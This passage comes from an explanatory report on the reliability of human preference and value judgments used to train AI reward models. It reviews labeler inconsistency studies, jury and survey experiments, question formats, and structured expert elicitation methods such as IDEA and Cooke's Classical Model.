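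The longest gap between ratings was six months, in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026). The result comes from one annotator, who re-rated a set of images and reached a weighted kappa of 0.54, which is only moderate agreement. Weighted kappa penalizes large changes more than small ones, and most of the annotator's changes were to a neighboring score.

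### Near-repeats in two public datasets

Few public datasets contain deliberate repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones. They searched PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses, and *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people rated how harmful a prompt is without seeing any response. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

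These figures are not retest rates, because many of the paired items were different. The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues consider the prompts in four of these pairs different in substance. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about pupils. In 106 cases from those four pairs, labelers rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers had predicted. So about 44% of the 240 cases counted as inconsistencies were sensible distinctions between different prompts.

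The other three pairs are a fairer test, since the researchers judged them to be the same request in different words. In these pairs, 29.2% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One labeler gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The labelers may still have noticed a difference that the researchers didn't, since on average they rated the first of the two reactor prompts 15 points higher.

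In PRISM, the prompts were almost always identical, but the responses often differed. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same response, and only 44 of those had responses from the same model. A robustness check with a much larger pool of pairs gives an inconsistency rate of 55% instead of 19.9%. Participants rated several models' answers to the same opening prompt, so the larger pool probably includes many pairs that compare a good answer with a bad one.

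Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 exact repeats by hand. They classified 25 as answers without any real preference behind them, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as mistakes such as misreading, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They selected these 44 cases for having a gap of at least 15 points, which excluded the stable repeats, so the 57% share of answers without a real preference doesn't apply to labels in general.

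The selection also makes it impossible to tell which content is least stable. Of the 44 cases, 18 were greetings and similar small talk, and four involved political or moral values. If PRISM contained 900 repeated greetings and 20 repeated value questions, for example, the rates of inconsistency would be 2% for greetings and 20% for values. The classification is also partly a matter of definition, because the researchers treated the lack of anything to prefer as a reason to call an answer a non-preference.

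### Health, public goods and politics

For decades, health economists have retested the values people give to states of health, on a scale where 0 usually means death and 1 means full health. In a standard gamble, the person says what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be as good as living in the state for certain. In a time trade-off, the person says how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in the state, so an answer of seven years gives a value of 0.7. On a visual scale, the person marks a point on a line.

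Debra Froberg and Robert Kane reviewed the early retests in 1989. When people were asked again within about a week, reliability was roughly 0.8 for the gamble, the visual scale and the time trade-off. After a year, it was about 0.6 for the time trade-off and about 0.5 for the other two.

Those coefficients are respectable but leave room for large changes in individual answers. If values have a standard deviation of SD, the difference between a person's two answers has a standard deviation of

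SD · √(2 · (1 − R)).

If answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 across people and a test-retest reliability of 0.8, the difference between one person's two answers has a standard deviation of about 0.19. Someone who values a state at 0.7 this week could easily say 0.5 or 0.9 next week. Those two answers correspond to odds of 1:1 and 9:1 in a gamble.

Stated willingness to pay is about as reliable. In a 2001 review of surveys that ask what people would pay for public goods such as clean water, Richard Carson, Nicholas Flores and Norman Meade reported that the correlation between the amounts the same people gave on two occasions usually falls between 0.5 and 0.9. Averages can be steadier than individual answers. Two years after a national survey about preventing oil spills, Carson and other colleagues repeated it with new respondents and got nearly the same results. This is more reassuring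 for a developer who needs the average of a large group than for one who relies on a single physician's points.

People answer even less consistently when they have never thought about the question. The political scientist Philip Converse analyzed interviews that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, the correlation between people's answers in different years was low. Converse argued in 1964 that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway. Political scientists now call such answers non-attitudes.

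Converse used the three rounds of interviews to test whether people were answering at random or changing their minds. If opinions drift gradually, a correlation of 0.5 over two years should fall to about 0.25 over four. If some people have fixed opinions and the rest answer at random, it should stay at 0.5. On a question about leaving housing and electric power to private business, the correlation was about as high over four years as over two. Converse estimated that fewer than one person in five had a real opinion on it. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions also produce random errors in the answers of people who do have opinions. When he corrected for such errors statistically, opinions looked much more stable.

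Unlike in Converse's example, the reliability of health values falls with time, from about 0.8 to between 0.5 and 0.6 over a year. Random noise alone would not cause this decline, so either people remembered their answers when the gap was short, or some of them came to see the health states differently.

### Why answers change

Inattention explains some of the changes. In PRISM, one chatbot merely repeated the user's words, and a labeler rated this failure 91 on one occasion and 50 on another. But inattention is a poor explanation for the changes in the kidney studies. On the three difficult pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, people took longer to give answers that went against their usual choice than answers that matched it (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on one pair). Excluding the quick answers didn't raise stability. When asked to confirm each choice, participants went back less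 than 2% of the time, so accidental clicks are an unlikely cause.

Difficulty is a better explanation. People were more likely to change their answer when their estimated weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores. On the difficult pairs, the correlation between stability and the difference in scores was 0.54. That result is slightly circular, because Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights partly from the repeated pairs, and changing an answer to a pair makes its estimated scores closer. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the weights from only the other pairs, and still found the link.

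Someone who finds two patients almost equal can choose differently each time without being confused about their values. If the two options are nearly equal to that person, a changed answer does little harm. But close calls matter a great deal for measuring magnitudes, because an indifference probability is by definition a close call. The kidney studies suggest that answers to close calls are the least stable.

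The pairs of equivalent prompts in PluriHarms suggest that people have constructed preferences, which they form while answering, so their judgments depend on the wording. Such a judgment may be sincere and well reasoned, but the person might no longer agree with it when a developer later applies it to a differently worded prompt.

Some people also change their minds for good reasons. Keswani and colleagues found that many of their more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These participants may have learned what mattered to them, in which case a developer should use their later answers. Or they may have got tired and stopped reading the whole table, in which case their earlier answers are better. The choices fit both explanations, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons too.

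Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers need to know why a person's answers are inconsistent because different causes call for different remedies. A developer should discard an answer with no preference behind it, rewrite a question that people misread, and use a constructed preference only for situations similar to the one in which the person formed it. The researchers agree that developers could instead extend the Bradley-Terry model with a separate noise parameter for each labeler and each item, and estimate from the data how much each answer should count. But this would only give all three kinds of answer less weight.

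Richer noise models also need repeated questions to work well. With one answer per question, a model can learn that a labeler is unreliable only by comparing them with other people, so it will treat a careful labeler with unusual values much like a careless one. Asking the same labeler the same question again can distinguish the two.

### Removing inconsistent labelers

If a developer drops the labelers who contradict themselves, the harm verdicts can change. Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms labelers into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and the more consistent half rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers then drew groups of five labelers and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent labelers changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

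Their measure of consistency was not a retest, however. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so they calculated, for each labeler and each theme such as privacy or self-harm,

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected from random sets of the same person's ratings.

Suppose one labeler rates five privacy prompts at 90, 95, 100, 100 and 95, and another rates them at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The second labeler will normally look much less consistent, but if the prompts range from harmless to dangerous, this labeler may be making finer distinctions and might repeat every rating exactly if asked again. A strict labeler whose ratings cluster near 100 has little room to vary. This could explain at least part of the finding that consistent labelers are stricter, so that finding is weak evidence that unstable people are too permissive.

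The 18.6% figure is also hard to reconstruct. The paper's appendix reports 17 prompts that flipped when only the more consistent half voted and 11 that flipped when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, and 28 out of 150 is 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine the two counts. If so, filtering out the less consistent half would have flipped 17 prompts, or about 11%. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether any such filter improves a reward model.

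In *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested common filters for removing careless or dishonest labelers on two datasets where the original researchers had already identified such people. These "spammers" made up 15% of the labelers in a dataset about harmful chatbot conversations and 19% in a survey of online workers. The filters score people mainly by how well they agree with others, and often removed honest labelers with minority views. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of labelers. Beyond that, every filter moved the average label further from the average of the honest labelers.

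Most spammers gave answers that looked much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer instead of clicking at random. A retest would miss these repeaters, because someone who answers "not harmful" to everything will do so again next week and get a perfect score. An honest labeler who struggles with close calls will score lower.

A labeler who consistently misreads the question, such as one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", passes for the same reason. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that a language model scored the sections of research articles more reproducibly than human annotators did, but warns that a model can also repeat the same systematic bias every time.

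Paying labelers to be consistent could make their labels worse. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes showing labelers some items twice and basing their pay partly on how often their answers match. That would discourage random clicking, but it would also reward labelers for remembering their answers or following an easily repeated rule, such as always choosing the longer response.

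## Experiments on how the question is asked

The wording and layout of a question also affect how consistently people answer it. Developers who collect preference data mostly use four formats: binary choices, graded comparisons that also record how much better one response is, ratings of single responses, and sliders.

For Llama 2, a language model released in 2023, Meta had labelers rate the response they chose as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the other. Meta's researchers converted these ratings to numbers for training, trying 3, 2, 1 and 0 in one version and 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 in another. Both versions space the levels equally, though no labeler had said the steps were equal. Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset (2024) uses a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) uses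 the same scale. The 2026 study of repeated ChatGPT comparisons described earlier had five options, and PluriHarms had a 100-point scale. The phrase "preference selection" in Anthropic's July 2026 system card could refer to any of the comparison formats.

People often use only part of a rating scale. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) rated questions that peer reviewers and language models had asked about research papers, scoring each from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. After a quarter of the work, over 85% of the ratings were a 1 or a 5, so they switched to yes or no. The raters were the researchers, and many of the questions may really have been very good or very bad. But a developer who wanted to learn magnitudes from those ratings would have got little more than a binary label.

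### Jurors who agree about punishment but not about dollars

The best-known experiment on this problem concerns punitive damages, the money a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensation. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, tested how people decide the amount. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid them $35 each, according to their less technical account, *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997). The participants read up to ten short cases in which a customer sued a company over an injury. Some rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, others rated how severely it should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6, and the rest set an award in dollars.

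People largely agreed in their punishment ratings. Men and women, rich and poor, and people of different races, ages and levels of education ranked the cases in much the same order. The dollar awards were erratic. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sunstein and Olivier Sibony reanalyzed the data and attributed 51% of the variance in the ratings and 94% of the variance in the dollar awards to differences between people judging the same case.

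In the notation used earlier for reliability, a single judgment therefore has an R of 0.49 for punishment and 0.06 for dollars (this R measures agreement between people, since nobody judged a case twice). The Spearman-Brown formula shows what happens if twelve jurors average their answers:

punishment: 12 · 0.49 / (1 + 11 · 0.49) ≈ 0.92,

dollars: 12 · 0.06 / (1 + 11 · 0.06) ≈ 0.43.

Two juries that averaged their punishment ratings would almost always rank the cases alike, and two that averaged their dollar awards often would not.

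The researchers blame the dollar scale, which has no upper limit and no shared reference point. Suppose two jurors think one company deserves ten times the punishment of another. The first juror awards $100,000 and $1 million, and the second awards $5 million and $50 million. They agree about the ratio, but each had to invent a unit, and the second juror's is 50 times as large. If a court averages their awards, the result depends almost entirely on the second juror.

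If this account is right, people should disagree less once the units are removed, and *Noise* reports that they did. When the analysts replaced each person's dollar amounts with that person's ranking of the cases, the share of variance due to noise fell from 94% to 49%, about the same as for the punishment ratings. Sunstein and colleagues accept that the logarithms of real jury awards are fairly predictable, but they point out that companies have to pay the actual dollar amounts. AI training has the same problem because it adds up the rewards themselves, not their logarithms.

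A shared anchor would give everyone the same unit. If the court told both jurors that the milder case normally leads to an award of $500,000, both would award ten times that, $5 million, in the other. But they would also agree if the court said $5,000 instead, so their agreement would be no evidence that the amounts are right. An anchor also can't resolve a disagreement about the ratio between the two awards.

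Sunstein and colleagues suggest letting jurors place a case among several reference cases, or rate it on a bounded scale, and then converting the result to dollars with a formula, which could come from a large survey or from experts. A developer could similarly show every labeler a few improvements with stated values, such as a corrected drug dose worth 100. The labelers' numbers would then share a unit, and the developer would be responsible for the reference values.

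On bounded scales, people who saw a case by itself tended to put it near the middle, so they distinguished less between mild and serious cases than people who saw several. People also can't use a scale from 0 to 6 to say that one outcome is a thousand times as bad as another.

Later experiments confirmed the main result. The 2002 book *Punitive Damages* reports that people agreed in their moral judgments but set erratic awards, in experiments with more than 600 mock juries and 8,000 citizens. Discussion didn't help, because when Kahneman and colleagues had more than 500 mock juries deliberate, large awards became much larger and small ones smaller. However, the same group of researchers ran most of this work, and Exxon paid for part of it while fighting a huge punitive award. Because of that funding, the US Supreme Court declined to rely on the research when it decided Exxon's case in 2008.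 The original study also covered only injuries from products and left open whether people would agree as well about harassment or discrimination.

### Prices that depend on the question

The jurors at least agreed on an order. In other experiments, even the order changes with the question. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of gambles like these:

- a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1
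- a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2

The safer gamble and the long shot are worth almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94). Many people choose the safer gamble but ask a higher price for the long shot. Of the 173 participants in one experiment, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer gamble. When people price the long shot, they seem to start from its $16 prize and adjust too little for the risk.

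This effect, called preference reversal, has replicated well. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated it with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried in 1979 to show that it came from poor experimental methods, but found it again with real money at stake. But Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported in 1990 that the reversals mostly disappeared after people got a kind of feedback that labelers never get: experimenters repeatedly took their money by trading with them at the inconsistent prices they had set.

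A second line of research found that people's answers can be orderly even when their scale is arbitrary. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had 55 business students treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, say whether they would buy various products at that price, and then state the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But more than 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. The researchers called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness".

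Attempts to replicate the effect of random anchors on prices have had mixed results. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak effects in 2012. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated a different experiment from the original study in 2014 and found much weaker effects than it had. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate effect on average. Anchors have a large and dependable effect on guesses about facts, such as the distance between two cities. A project with 36 samples of participants confirmed this in 2014.

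Even a moderate effect would be a problem for preference data. If the first example of the day leads a labeler to rate a small improvement 10 on Monday and 30 on Friday, the Friday prompts will get too much weight in training. Retesting either session with the same first example would not reveal this.

A third set of experiments tested whether people would pay more for a larger benefit. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People may have pictured one oil-soaked bird and based their answer on how it made them feel.

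That study is a poor guide to surveys in general. The questionnaire also described the three losses as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, so some respondents may have regarded all three as tiny. Exxon paid for this research too. Richard Carson reviewed the literature in 1997 and found that most surveys that tested for an effect of quantity detected one. However, a detectable increase can still be far too small. If people offer $80 to save 2,000 birds and $100 to save 200,000, their answers vary with quantity but are useless for deciding between the two programs.

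Showing people the options together can make their valuations more reliable. In 1998, Christopher Hsee asked people to price one or both of two sets of dishes. The first had 24 intact dishes, and the second had the same 24 plus seven more intact dishes and nine broken ones. People who saw only the first set offered $33, and people who saw only the second offered $23. Those who saw both offered $30 for the first and $32 for the second. Andrew Vonasch and colleagues mostly replicated Hsee's results in 2023. A labeler who rates one response at a time is in the same position as the people who saw one set, and may mark down a long answer for one clumsy sentence even if it contains everything useful in a shorter answer.

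### Ratings against choices in AI data

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for conflicts of this kind in preference data. Thirteen online workers rated chatbot responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the same responses in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers combined three workers' answers for each item and converted the ratings into preferences, so a response rated 5 beat one rated 4. They then checked whether these preferences matched the direct comparisons on 500 pairs.

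| Verdicts from ratings and from choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The same | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format, a preference in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

The paper's main finding is that the formats disagree on about 60% of pairs. Most of those disagreements involve a tie, and the formats favored opposite options in only about one pair in seven. But two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same number of ties would match on 33% of pairs, so the observed 40.6% agreement is weak.

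It is less clear that the format is to blame, because different people answered in each one. The paper also reports how often a single worker's choices agreed with the majority of three others in the same format, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. That figure is 62.7%. By the same rule, the agreement between ratings and choices is

40.6% + 45.0% / 2 = 63.1%.

So changing both the people and the format produced about as much disagreement as changing only the people. The format probably has some effect, since two verdicts that each combine three people's answers should agree more often than one person agrees with a majority. But a fair test would have the same people answer in both formats and repeat each format.

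People seem to attend to different things when they compare responses than when they rate them one at a time. Bansal and colleagues asked workers to explain their judgments of one pair of responses. Those who compared the two said they liked the denser response and found the other dull, while those who rated each response singly marked the denser one down for being dense.

The question format can also affect which AI system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged by choosing, the system trained on choices improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0, respectively. The large advantage of the system trained on choices disappeared, but the 0.7-point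 gap is too small to show that rating favors the system trained on ratings.

### Sliders and best-worst choices

A slider combines a comparison with a magnitude. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two videos of a robot arm bringing a drink to a customer. People moved a slider towards the video they preferred, from −1 at one end to 1 at the other in steps of 0.1. The model behind it assumes that, apart from noise,

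slider position = (reward of one path − reward of the other) / (α · δ),

where δ is the largest difference in reward between any two paths for that person, and α is the fraction of δ at which the person already pushes the slider to the end. Anything beyond the end counts as 1 or −1. If δ is 10 and α is 0.5, gaps of 5 and 10 both end up at 1. The program estimates the product α · δ for each person from their answers, so it doesn't assume that two people mean the same thing by 0.6.

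In two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, each person answered ten questions with a slider and ten by making a choice, with "about equal" as an option. The program predicted people's later slider answers better when it had learned from sliders than when it had learned from choices. But this main test favored the slider, because a program that has seen someone use a slider can learn that person's habits with it as well as their values. Participants were no more satisfied with the robot behavior the program chose after learning from sliders than after learning from choices, and they found the choices slightly easier.

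The answers were noisy. After pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to 0.35, compared with 0.1 in their simulations. At that level, a person whose true preference is 0.3 will put a 21-position slider on the wrong side about one time in six, so much of the extra detail that the slider records over a choice is noise.

Best-worst scaling goes the other way and drops the numbers. A labeler sees, say, four items and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, A beats B, C and D, and B and C beat D. Two clicks therefore settle five of the six possible comparisons. The usual score of an item is

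(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown.

Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a rating scale in 2017, using people's judgments of how positive or negative about 3,200 English words and phrases were. They split each set of answers in half at random, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two. With the same total number of judgments, the best-worst scores were more reliable. In 2018, Geoff Hollis and Chris Westbury compared best-worst choices with ratings and free numeric estimates for properties of words such as how concrete they are. Best-worst scores usually predicted other data about the words better and needed fewer judgments. Hollis and Westbury also saw signs that the formats measured somewhat different things.

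Sorting words by how positive they sound is easier than judging medical advice, and the better reliability came from combining many people's answers. As with win rates, an improvement that always comes out best scores 1, whether it saves a life or narrowly beats three trivial corrections. Best-worst choices can produce a more dependable order, but developers need another kind of question to measure how far apart the items are.

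### Training the people who answer

Researchers can also change how people approach a question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to get people to judge clips of a delivery van by either total reward or regret, the two rules described earlier. They first taught all participants what everything in the game was worth, so that they could check which rule the answers followed.

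In the first study, people saw each clip's total reward or its regret but were not told to use it. In the second, they learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practiced with feedback. The third study changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the others asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Moved towards total reward | Moved towards regret |
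|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the quantity on the screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the rule and tested it on the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the rule and tested it on a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

Showing labelers the quantity is impossible in practice, because a developer who knew the true reward wouldn't need them. Developers can train labelers instead, but this is tiring for them. People who had learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people already judged largely by regret.

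Rewording a question takes almost no effort, but the effects are small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleports, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked which path people would "prefer to start with", to make them consider where the van ended up. The answers moved significantly towards regret, which wasn't the intended rule. The question about decision-making had no significant effect in this version. Each group had about ten people, and the significance tests compared individual answers rather than people, so even the positive results need repeating.

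Such interventions can improve measurement, but they can also impose the researcher's model. If a developer wants judgments of decisions and labelers are judging results, a clearer question improves measurement by removing the misunderstanding, without having to change the labelers' values. But people who have learned to apply a formula will give answers that fit it even if it describes their own judgment badly, so a better fit is not evidence of better measurement.

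The researchers knew the true rewards in the van experiments, so they could independently check the learned ones. Most of the interventions led the program to learn rewards that produced near-optimal driving more often. The exception was teaching people to add up rewards in the original game, after which their answers fitted the rule better but the learned rewards were worse. The researchers attribute this to the limits of what can be learned from total reward. Developers working with real labelers have no true reward to compare with, and one who looked only at the fit would have counted that training as a success.

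### Reflection before judging

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked people to think before they judged. In the first of two studies, 21 people decided whether a simulated farmer treated its neighbors respectfully while picking apples. Each person commented on a few examples. A language model, GPT-3.5, then listed features the person might be relying on and others to consider, and the person replied. Each person then labeled 50 new examples, and a language model predicted some of those labels from the conversation.

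The predictions had a balanced accuracy (an average that gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful behavior) of 68%, compared with 59% for a version that used people's comments on examples without the reflective conversation. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars, and balanced accuracy was 65% with the conversation and 53% without it.

The improvement has two possible explanations. Reflection may have helped people express what they already valued, or the language model may have taught them its own concept of respect. Several participants said that the model's suggestions had changed their idea of respect, and everyone labeled the test examples after the conversation. If people adopted the model's categories and used them for the labels, the conversation would predict those labels well, but the test would be measuring how well people had learned the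 model's concept. The change may still be welcome, as when a person realizes that taking apples from a neighbor's orchard matters. Having people label the examples before the conversation, after it and again a month later would have shown how much the labels changed and whether the change lasted.

The conversation took about 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second. At their labeling speed, people could have labeled another 59 farming examples or 78 driving dilemmas in that time. Blair and colleagues also trained small neural networks on 30 labels from each person, which would take seven or eight minutes to collect. For respect, such a network reached 59%, well below the conversation's 68%. For the driving dilemmas, the best one reached 79%, compared with 65% for the conversation. Reflection was therefore worth the time for a vague concept that people defined differently,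 while ordinary labels worked better when the features of each case were already clear.

### Which features are worth the time

The features that take the least effort have the best support. Showing items together takes little extra effort and helps people notice when one option contains more than another. A bounded scale or a shared reference value makes different people's numbers much more comparable and adds only the time it takes to read an example. Best-worst choices give a more reliable order than ratings for the same number of judgments. Sliders and long conversations have weaker support. Wilde and colleagues had participants rate how easy each format was but didn't report how long the answers took.

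Few of these experiments measured both reliability and validity. The jury studies measured whether people agreed, and the slider and reflection studies measured whether a program could predict answers that the same people gave in the same session. None of the studies of AI feedback in this section repeated the same questions with the same people on another day.

Validity is hard to measure for values, but a developer can include questions where one answer is clearly wrong. For example, one pair of responses could differ by a corrected drug dose, and a second pair by the same correction plus a corrected allergy warning. Whatever the labeler's values, the second improvement should be worth at least as much as the first. Different labelers could judge these pairs in different formats, then judge them again two weeks later. The developer could then count, for each format, how often labelers changed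 their numbers and how often they gave the larger improvement a lower value. The test also needs some pairs where the second improvement is clearly much larger, with equal numbers counted as a failure. Otherwise a format that led everyone to answer 50 every time would pass.

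## The track record of structured expert elicitation on factual questions

When a question has a true answer, researchers can check whether a way of asking it produces accurate answers. Scientists who advise on volcanoes, nuclear plants and food poisoning have run such checks for decades, because they rely on experts' estimates of quantities that nobody can measure in time. They gather these estimates through structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining and combining experts' numeric judgments.

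The results matter for AI training because value magnitudes often rest partly on facts, such as how many patients would die without an ambulance.

### Private estimates and group discussion

Groups of experts make mistakes that a lone expert can't. The first number anyone mentions pulls the others towards it, junior members defer to senior ones, and people can argue for an hour before noticing that they read the question differently. The IDEA protocol tries to avoid these problems and still let the experts talk. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) presents it as a combination of the most valuable steps from older protocols. It works like this:

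1. The experts investigate the question and answer it privately, so that nobody's first answer depends on a colleague's.
2. They see how their answers compare and discuss the reasons with a facilitator. This exposes misreadings and spreads evidence that only some of them had.
3. They estimate again, also privately, so they can change their minds (or refuse to) without an audience.
4. The organizer aggregates the second answers, usually by averaging, which cancels some of the individual errors.

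Each answer has four parts. For the earlier question of how many of 100 patients who follow some bad medical advice would need hospital treatment, an expert gives, in order, the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number, a best guess, and the percentage chance that the true number lies between the lowest and highest.

The order of the four parts is meant to reduce overconfidence, the habit of giving ranges that are too narrow. People who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it, so they consider low and high values first. They also choose their own confidence level, because the ranges people give when asked for 90% confidence usually contain the truth much less than 90% of the time. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found in 2010 that this four-step question reduced overconfidence.

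Because experts choose different confidence levels, the organizer stretches or shrinks the ranges to a common one:

new low = best − (best − low) · (common level / stated level),

and likewise for the high end. An expert who answers 50, 80, 60 and 60% gets a 90% range that is one and a half times as wide, from 45 to 90. This is only a convention. If the high end had been 85, the formula would have given 97.5, and at 90 it would have given 105 patients out of 100, which the organizer would have to cut to 100.

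Two older methods handle the discussion differently. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, the experts are kept apart. They fill in a questionnaire, read a facilitator's anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, often for three rounds. Anonymity prevents deference to famous colleagues, although experts can still drift towards whatever average they see. In the Sheffield method, SHELF, experts meet, make private estimates, and then agree on one probability distribution that an impartial observer of their discussion might hold. This takes full advantage of the exchange of evidence but depends on a facilitator who can stop a forceful expert from dictating the result.

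*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) tested IDEA on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The 76 participants, whose knowledge of the reef varied, were divided into eight groups and answered remotely. Their answers were scored once the events had happened. The group averages almost always beat the individual answers, and the answers improved after discussion.

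### Cooke's Classical Model

Averaging gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the Classical Model, at Delft University of Technology. It uses performance weighting, which gives more influence to experts who did better on questions whose answers the organizers know. Hanea and Nane (2021) explain the procedure in detail in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*.

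Experts answer each question with a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These are the numbers they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The three numbers create four intervals, which should contain the truth with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

Some of the questions are seed questions, whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn, but the experts don't know. In Hanea and Nane's example, experts who meet in November 2019 estimate vaccination figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December. A good seed question resembles the real ones and requires judgment instead of memory. Hanea and Nane recommend using at least 15 in a typical study, in the same format as the real questions. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on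 each other.

#### The calibration score

The organizers count how often the truth fell into each of an expert's four intervals. With 20 seed questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. Suppose one expert's counts are 6, 5, 5 and 4. The truth fell outside the expert's 90% range ten times instead of twice, so the ranges were far too narrow.

The calibration score expresses how bad this is. Let M be the number of seed questions, p₁ to p₄ the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) and s₁ to s₄ the observed shares (here 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2). The relative entropy measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones:

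I = s₁ · ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ · ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ · ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ · ln(s₄/p₄).

For this expert,

I = 0.3 · ln(6) + 2 · 0.25 · ln(0.556) + 0.2 · ln(4) ≈ 0.52.

If an expert's percentiles were exactly right, 2 · M · I would vary across sets of questions roughly as a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here 2 · M · I is about 20.8. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance, which is about 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Counts of exactly 1, 9, 9 and 1 give a score of 1.

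The score identifies terrible experts well but ranks decent ones poorly. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give identical 90% ranges for ten seed questions, but one also gets four medians exactly right. The expert with the exact medians scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because the scoring method treats a true value equal to the median as falling below it. They also show that the chi-square curve is only a rough approximation with ten questions. They therefore treat any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good and advise against reading much into differences above it.

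#### The information score and the weights

An expert could be perfectly calibrated and still useless. Someone who always gave enormously wide ranges on 18 questions and absurd ones on the other two could hit the expected counts without knowing anything. The information score therefore rewards experts for committing themselves. It uses relative entropy again, but now compares the expert's four probabilities with the share of the whole range of possible values that each interval covers. If those shares are r₁ to r₄,

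information = 0.05 · ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 · ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 · ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/r₄).

For a number between 0 and 100, the answers 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, so halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score. The answers 15, 17 and 75 span a wider range but also score 1.15, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. If a quantity has no natural limits, the analysts take the lowest and highest values that any expert gave and add a margin, usually 10%, at both ends.

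An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, averaged over the seed questions. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get zero weight. This invented panel answered 20 seed questions, and the cutoff is 0.05.

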